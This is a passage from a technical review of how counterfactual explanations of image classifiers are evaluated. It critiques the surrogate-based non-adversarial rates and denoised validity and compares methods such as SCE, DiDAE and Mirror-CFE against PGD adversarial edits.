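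Later methods try to do without a robust helper. Jeanneret and colleagues use the diffusion filter in ACE instead. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) prunes the classifier's adversarial gradient and combines the attack with a diffusion model. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* compares the classifier's gradient, patch by patch, with the direction in which a diffusion model would move to depict the target class, and sets the gradient to zero where the angle between them is too large. This filter can only remove parts of the gradient. It lowered FID from 21.7 to 14.0 and the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%, as one would expect if many of the easier flips had been adversarial.

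Other researchers still use robust networks, but in different roles. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses them to define distances between images, so that the search favours changes people would notice. Altmeyer and colleagues train the classifier adversarially, arguing that this removes implausible explanations from those a search can find. This avoids a second model, but the explanations apply to the retrained classifier, not the original.

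*Looking in the mirror* extends the objection to every method that adds an encoder or generator, arguing that they neglect the classifier's own features and decision boundaries. By that standard, PGD on a robust classifier is one of the few approaches whose visible changes come only from the classifier being explained.

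## Tests that separate adversarial edits from explanatory ones

PGD noise on an ordinary classifier can pass most benchmark metrics, and some diffusion methods produce edits that are hardly better. Two tests are meant to catch such edits directly. The surrogate test checks whether the label stays flipped when a different classifier labels the edited image, and denoised validity checks whether it stays flipped after the image is blurred.

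### The surrogate test step by step

Bender and colleagues proposed the four-step surrogate test in their 2025 paper on designing counterfactual methods. They reason that an adversarial pattern depends on one network's particular weights, whereas darker hair should change the prediction of any network that classifies images in the same way.

1. The researchers train a second classifier, the surrogate, to reproduce the answers of the classifier they want to explain. This kind of training is called distillation. The surrogate starts from different random weights.
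2. The explanation method edits the factual images until the original classifier predicts the target class.
3. Both classifiers label the edited images.
4. The researchers count the images that flip the original classifier and those that flip both.

The non-adversarial rate (NA) of 2025 divides one count by the other:

$$\mathrm{NA}=\frac{N_{\text{flip both}}}{N_{\text{flip original}}}$$

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, divide by all $N$ attempts instead and call the result the non-adversarial flip rate (NAFR):

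$$\mathrm{NAFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x'_i)=y'_i\;\wedge\;g(x'_i)=y'_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the original classifier, $g$ the surrogate, $x'_i$ an edited image and $y'_i$ its target class. NAFR is therefore the flip rate multiplied by NA.

Suppose one method flips 100 of 200 portraits and the surrogate confirms 80 of those flips, while a second method flips 180 and the surrogate confirms 90. The first method has the higher NA (80% against 50%), but the second has the higher NAFR (45% against 40%). A low NAFR can mean that the edits were adversarial or that they never flipped the label, so it should be reported with the flip rate. For PGD on an undefended classifier, NA and NAFR are nearly equal because the flip rate is close to 100%.

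Bender and Morik call the surrogate a "ground-truth oracle", which is misleading because it learns the original classifier's predictions, not the true labels. Learning the predictions is an advantage for explanations. If a beard lowers the classifier's score for "blond", it also lowers a good surrogate's score, so the surrogate accepts the beard edit that Freiesleben's true-label criterion would count as adversarial.

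### SCE and the 2025 results

Bender and colleagues developed the test together with a method called SCE (smooth counterfactual explorer). Like ACE, SCE sends gradients through a diffusion model, but it takes them from a smoothed copy of the classifier. This copy is a student network trained to match the original on attacked images and on blends of two images, with softened labels. After every step, SCE restores the regions that did not need to change. It stops when the original classifier's prediction flips. To make a second counterfactual of the same photograph, it blocks the changes it made in the first.

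The comparison covers smiling and blond hair in CelebA, smiling in portraits with a copyright tag that correlates with smiles, tumours in tissue images (Camelyon17), and an artificial data set called Square. In Square, the classifier is meant to classify the brightness of a small square, but it learns to use the background brightness, which correlates with the square's. In each cell below, the first number is the published NA and the second is the NAFR it implies, both in per cent.

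| Data set, classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, ResNet-18 | 98.0 / 97.0 | 91.0 / 91.0 | 78.0 / 78.0 | 92.6 / 75.0 |
| Blond, ResNet-18 | 80.4 / 41.0 | 64.1 / 59.0 | 52.3 / 39.2 | 97.8 / 89.0 |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 55.9 / 19.0 | 12.4 / 11.0 | 14.8 / 8.5 | 100.0 / 94.0 |
| Smile with tag, ViT-16B | 54.6 / 32.2 | 15.6 / 14.0 | 10.7 / 8.0 | 63.9 / 42.5 |
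| Square, ResNet-18 | 100.0 / 3.4 | 28.4 / 9.1 | 36.7 / 8.8 | 96.1 / 96.1 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | 29.2 / 16.5 | 44.6 / 41.5 | 60.0 / 46.5 | 100.0 / 53.0 |

Much of this would not be visible from the flip rate alone. On the tagged portraits, DiME flipped 88.5% of the ResNet-18's labels, but only about one in eight of those flips carried over to the surrogate.

The denominator also changes the ranking. On Square, ACE has an NA of 100% because the surrogate confirmed every flip, but ACE flipped only 3.4% of the images. On "smile", SCE is second by NA and last by NAFR. Bender and colleagues write that SCE has the best NA in five of the six settings, which is true only if ACE's result on Square is excluded.

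SCE has an advantage in this test. Its search follows the gradient of one distilled copy and stops when the edit also works on the original classifier, so its edits usually have to work on two networks before they are tested on the surrogate. This makes them more likely to work on the surrogate too, whether or not a person could interpret them.

An ablation on Square gives the closest thing to a PGD result. Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from the gradient search but kept the smoothed classifier and the sparsity steps. The flip rate fell from 100% to 48.5% and NA from 96.1% to 41.4%. They take the fall in NA as evidence that the diffusion model protects against adversarial edits, which is reasonable. But 41.4% is higher than the NA of DiME and FastDiME on the same data, and both use a diffusion model. Either those two methods make very poor edits or an attack-like search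 can do rather well on this test.

### DiDAE and the 2026 results

Bender and Morik's method, DiDAE, avoids gradient search. A frozen foundation model, such as the image encoder CLIP, turns the photograph into a list of numbers $z$. A dictionary supplies directions $v_k$ in this space, some of which correspond to attributes like hair colour. A linear model with weights $w$ imitates the classifier there, and DiDAE moves along one direction until the linear score changes sign:

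$$z'=z-\frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k$$

The new score is $w^\top z-2w^\top z=-w^\top z$, as intended. A diffusion model then turns $z'$ back into a picture.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) extended the method in October. DiDAE now moves a component only as far as the largest or smallest value it takes in real images, and a more exact procedure preserves the rest of the photograph. The table shows NAFR in per cent for ResNet-18 classifiers in both papers.

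| Method | Square, January | Square, October | Blond, January | Blond, October | Camelyon17, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 6.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 19.5 | 49.5 |
| ACE | 0.0 | 1.2 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 19.0 |
| FastDiME | 6.5 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 34.6 |
| SCE | 36.0 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 43.0 |
| DiDAE | 17.5 | 81.9 | 42.0 | 58.9 | 58.3 |

The January paper also includes explanations of linear classifiers that take a foundation model's output as input. With OpenCLIP on the "blond" task, NAFR was 10.5% for DiME, 11.5% for both ACE and FastDiME, and 49.0% for DiDAE. SCE has no score because it cannot explain such classifiers.

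DiDAE's improvement on Square may come from the changes to the method, but SCE's rise from 36.0% to 92.1% is harder to explain. In October, each method had two attempts per photograph, and the score used the attempt in which the original classifier was more confident. If second attempts succeed no more often than first ones, the extra attempt could raise the score from 36% to at most 72%. The surrogate, the classifier or some setting must also have changed, so NAFR values from different papers are not comparable, even for the same method and data set.

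Small differences within a column are also weak evidence. The October comparison on "blond" ran DiME, ACE and SCE once each on 200 photographs. ACE led DiME by 11 images, which could easily be chance.

The October paper reports an NA of 19.9% for DiME on the same task. If NA and NAFR count the same images, DiME flipped about 98% of the labels, and the surrogate rejected four in five of those flips.

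NAFR can also penalise a clean edit. The 2026 "blond" classifiers were trained on photographs in which hair colour and gender almost always went together, so they use both. When DiDAE changes only the hair, the face still counts towards the old label, and Bender, Kunz and colleagues describe the outcome as close to a coin toss. An older method, DAE, changes hair colour, make-up and gender together. Its NA is 95.4%, compared with DiDAE's 82.7%, but its edits reveal less about which feature mattered.

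### Perturbations that transfer

The surrogate test assumes that adversarial patterns depend on one network's weights. Often they do not. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial examples exploit real regularities in the training images that people cannot see. They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number. For labels $y$ of −1 or 1, it is useful if

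$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\phi(x)\,]\ge\rho$$

for some positive $\rho$, and robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

with $\gamma$ also positive. In the earlier zebra example, the stripes are robustly useful, while the cue of 0.01 is useful but not robust.

The best evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" comes from an experiment with wrong labels. The researchers chose a random target class for each training image and added a small perturbation that made a standard network predict that class. They then labelled each image with its target class, so nearly the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on this set still classified unmodified test images well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real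 images of the target classes.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer because separately trained networks learn the same non-robust features. A surrogate is especially likely to learn them if it is trained on the same photographs, and training it to match the original network's outputs makes this more likely still. An invisible PGD edit that exploits such a feature can then flip both networks' predictions and count as non-adversarial. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial examples have been constructed that do not use these features, and a surrogate should detect those.

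The tasks above make transfer easier still because each has only two classes, so any perturbation that changes the surrogate's prediction counts as a flip to the target. With a thousand classes, the surrogate would have to predict the same wrong class as the original model. This is also possible. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, and uses this to construct highly effective targeted attacks that transfer.

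A high NA cannot show that an edit is understandable, because a viewer learns nothing from an invisible pattern even if the classifier uses it. Ilyas and colleagues point out that explanations which favour features people recognise can hide others that the model uses. If the invisible pattern is one of these, the edit is faithful to the classifier, which is a reason to accept it, and Bender and colleagues list NA as a measure of fidelity.

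Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass both NA and NAFR, and they believe something like this happened with SCE. They publish the edits of 16 randomly chosen portraits, including failures. DiME and ACE flip the labels of most portraits through low-contrast changes. SCE flips labels reliably, but often by painting masks and textures on the faces, which its NAFR of 96.5% does not reflect.

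### Choosing and checking the surrogate

A different kind of surrogate might share fewer of the original's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features useful in supervised learning are of little use in methods that learn without labels, namely contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models. They call them "paradigm-wise shortcuts". Their result suggests training the surrogate as a small classifier on top of a self-supervised network.

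However, such a surrogate may imitate the original model less well. In the 2026 papers, foreground and background brightness agree in 98% of Square's training images. A surrogate that uses the foreground can therefore match an original that uses the background on nearly all of these images, but it would reject an edit that correctly reveals the original's reliance on the background. The distillation data should include enough images in which the two cues conflict.

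Two checks of the surrogate on unedited images would make the scores easier to interpret. If the surrogate disagrees with the original classifier on 10% of real target-class images, even perfect edits will probably reach an NA of only about 90%. If it already assigns 10% of the factual images to the target class, an attack that does not transfer at all will still score about 10%. It would be better to count only factual images that both classifiers assign to the original class, and to report how many remain.

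### Denoised validity

Blurring an image removes fine detail, including much of the noise that PGD adds. Denoised validity is the flip rate after this treatment:

$$\mathrm{DV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(f(B_\sigma(x'_i))=y'_i\big)$$

where $B_\sigma$ is a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ pixels. *Looking in the mirror* introduces the score along with a method called Mirror-CFE, and treats a large drop from ordinary validity as a sign of adversarial edits. The test needs no second network.

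Mirror-CFE uses the classifier's own features as its starting point. If $z$ holds the features of the factual image, and $w$ and $b$ are the differences between the target and the original class in weights and bias, it moves to

$$z_k=z-2k\,\frac{w^\top z+b}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

At $k=0.5$ the two classes are equally likely, and at $k=1$ the point is the mirror image of the original across the decision boundary. (The printed formula divides by $\|w\|$ only once, so it is correct only if $w$ has length 1.) A separate network learns to turn these points into pictures. When trained with an ordinary penalty for distance from the factual image, this network added invisible noise that changed the label. The final version replaces the penalty with one that preserves relative distances between images.

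The paper includes a PGD row, so it is a rare case where researchers tried a test for adversarial edits on an actual attack. MNIST contains handwritten digits, F-MNIST clothing and B-MNIST blood cells. The table shows validity before and after the blur.

| Method | MNIST | F-MNIST | B-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.00 → 0.74 | 1.00 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| ExpGAN | 1.00 → 0.61 | 0.99 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.50 |
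| C3LT | 1.00 → 0.79 | 1.00 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| REVISE | 0.02 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.08 | 0.11 → 0.37 |
| CEM | 0.03 → 0.16 | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.14 → 0.44 |
| Mirror-CFE, first flip | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Mirror-CFE, mirror image | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.99 → 0.98 |

PGD largely passes the blur test. On blood cells, blurring does not affect PGD's flip rate, so Mirror-CFE's score of 0.99 on that data set is not evidence that its edits are more than noise. On digits, the test does separate the two methods, because blurring lowers PGD's flip rate by 26 points and Mirror-CFE's by one. But ExpGAN, a generative method whose edits visibly resemble the target class, loses more than PGD on all three data sets.

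PGD probably passes because the attack was strong. Its average pixel change on digits was 0.42, the largest of any method, compared with 0.16 for Mirror-CFE's first flip. A fairer check would use the smallest budget that still flips the label, and PGD would probably lose more of its flips at that budget.

*Looking in the mirror* describes Mirror-CFE's first flip as adversarial in the pictured blood-cell example and in two of the three pictured clothing examples. Yet the first-flip version has a denoised validity of 0.99 on both data sets. If those examples are typical, the test accepts edits that its inventors consider adversarial.

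#### REVISE and CEM

The paper reports that REVISE, which searches the codes of a generative model, and CEM, another optimisation method, have the best L1, LPIPS and FID scores, and suggests that this may be because they produce adversarial examples. The table supports the claim about the scores for digits and, apart from a tie on L1, for blood cells. On clothing, Mirror-CFE is best on all three metrics.

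A simpler explanation for most of these good scores is that nearly unchanged images do well on them whether or not the label flips. Only 2% to 19% of the edits by REVISE and CEM are valid, so most are not successful attacks either. However, REVISE reported finding a counterfactual for 90% of the digits, while the classifier accepted only 2%. The edits may have been so faint that saving the image undid them, but the paper does not test this.

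Their validity also rises after blurring in four of six cases. On blood cells, CEM's validity goes from 0.14 to 0.44, so the blur must have moved at least 30% of the images into the target class. Denoised validity therefore counts both flips that survived the blur and flips that the blur caused. One can separate the two by counting only edits that were valid before blurring, and by blurring the unedited images to see how many change class.

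### What blur removes

Blur weakens any fine pattern, whatever its origin. A regular stripe pattern that repeats every $p$ pixels keeps the following share of its contrast:

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}$$

A Gaussian blur with $\sigma=1$ preserves less than 1% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 2 pixels, 29% in stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, and 73% in stripes that repeat every 8 pixels. In the clothing data, many shirts are checked, and Mirror-CFE turned a checked garment from "shirt" into "coat" by removing the checks. An edit in the other direction would have to add them. On a 28-pixel image the checks can be only a few pixels wide, so a blur could erase the explanation, and the test would classify the edit as adversarial.

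The width of the blur has to suit the resolution and the features that matter. Blurring real photographs of the target class first would help. If the classifier no longer recognises them, the blur is too strong for the test to be useful.

### Attacks that anticipate the test

An attacker who knows about the blur can include it in the search, with the loss

$$L(f(x'),y')+L(f(B_\sigma(x')),y')$$

PGD can search for a perturbation that works both with and without blurring. A linear classifier gives a rough estimate of how much larger this perturbation must be. Blurring the perturbation has the same effect as blurring the classifier's weights, and if these vary independently from pixel to pixel, a blur with $\sigma=1$ reduces their typical size to about 28%. If the blur does not change the starting score, an attack that worked at 1/255 would then need roughly 3.5/255 to work after blurring. Few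 people would notice a perturbation of either size.

An attacker can also add the surrogate's loss and flip both networks' predictions at once. Neither attack needs a generative model or a visible change. ACE already does something similar, with a diffusion filter in place of the blur. Its edits can survive that filter and still fail to flip a surrogate's prediction.

A developer can optimise for the test without intending to cheat, by trying many settings and keeping those with the highest NAFR. Training a fresh surrogate after the method is final would reduce this problem, but it would not catch perturbations that transfer to every network.

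### Repairing the classifier as a test

Bender, Kunz and colleagues put more trust in another measure, Gain. They show each edited image to a teacher, which in most experiments is a classifier trained without the misleading correlation. If the edit flipped the original classifier's prediction without changing the feature that should matter, such as hair colour, they add the image to the training data with its original label. They then retrain the original classifier and test it on real photographs, giving equal weight to each combination of class and misleading feature. Gain is the share of the classifier's error that retraining removes, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 75% is a Gain of 50%.

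DiDAE's Gain on "blond" is 35.5% and SCE's is 23.4%, although SCE's NAFR is much higher. Bender, Kunz and colleagues consider Gain immune to adversarial edits because the classifier learns nothing from them.

An invisible PGD edit leaves the hair as it was, so the teacher would add the edited image to the training data with its original label. That amounts to adversarial training, which could raise or lower Gain. On Square, DiME has a NAFR of only 8.0% but a Gain of 69.1%. Perhaps a few good edits are enough on such simple images, as the paper suggests, or perhaps the adversarial edits helped too. Measuring Gain for PGD could distinguish these explanations.

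### Running PGD through the tests

The main comparison tables for SCE and DiDAE have no PGD row, so they don't show how an attack would score on NA or NAFR. Väth and colleagues found low agreement after removing their robust gradient, but this is only a rough guide, because the classifiers they used as judges learned from the true labels, and a distilled surrogate may be easier to fool.

To calibrate either test, researchers would run it on several sets made from the same factual images:

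- the unedited images, which show how often the surrogate or the blur produces the target label by itself
- PGD edits at the smallest successful budget
- PGD edits as large as the explanation method's own, continued to the same target probability
- PGD edits that include the surrogate or the blur in their loss

Real photographs of the target class give the highest score one can expect. A high score is not enough, however, because a photograph of someone else can pass both tests.

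If an explanation method has an NA of 80% and ordinary PGD has 10%, the method's edits clearly do something that the attack's do not. If PGD has 75%, the surrogate shares the original's weaknesses, and the test reveals little about either set of edits. A PGD attack that includes the surrogate in its loss may well score near 100%, so the test is only useful for methods that have not been optimised against it. People would still have to look at the edits, preferably unselected ones, without knowing which method made them. Bender, Kunz and colleagues list such a blinded study as future work, and it should include PGD edits.
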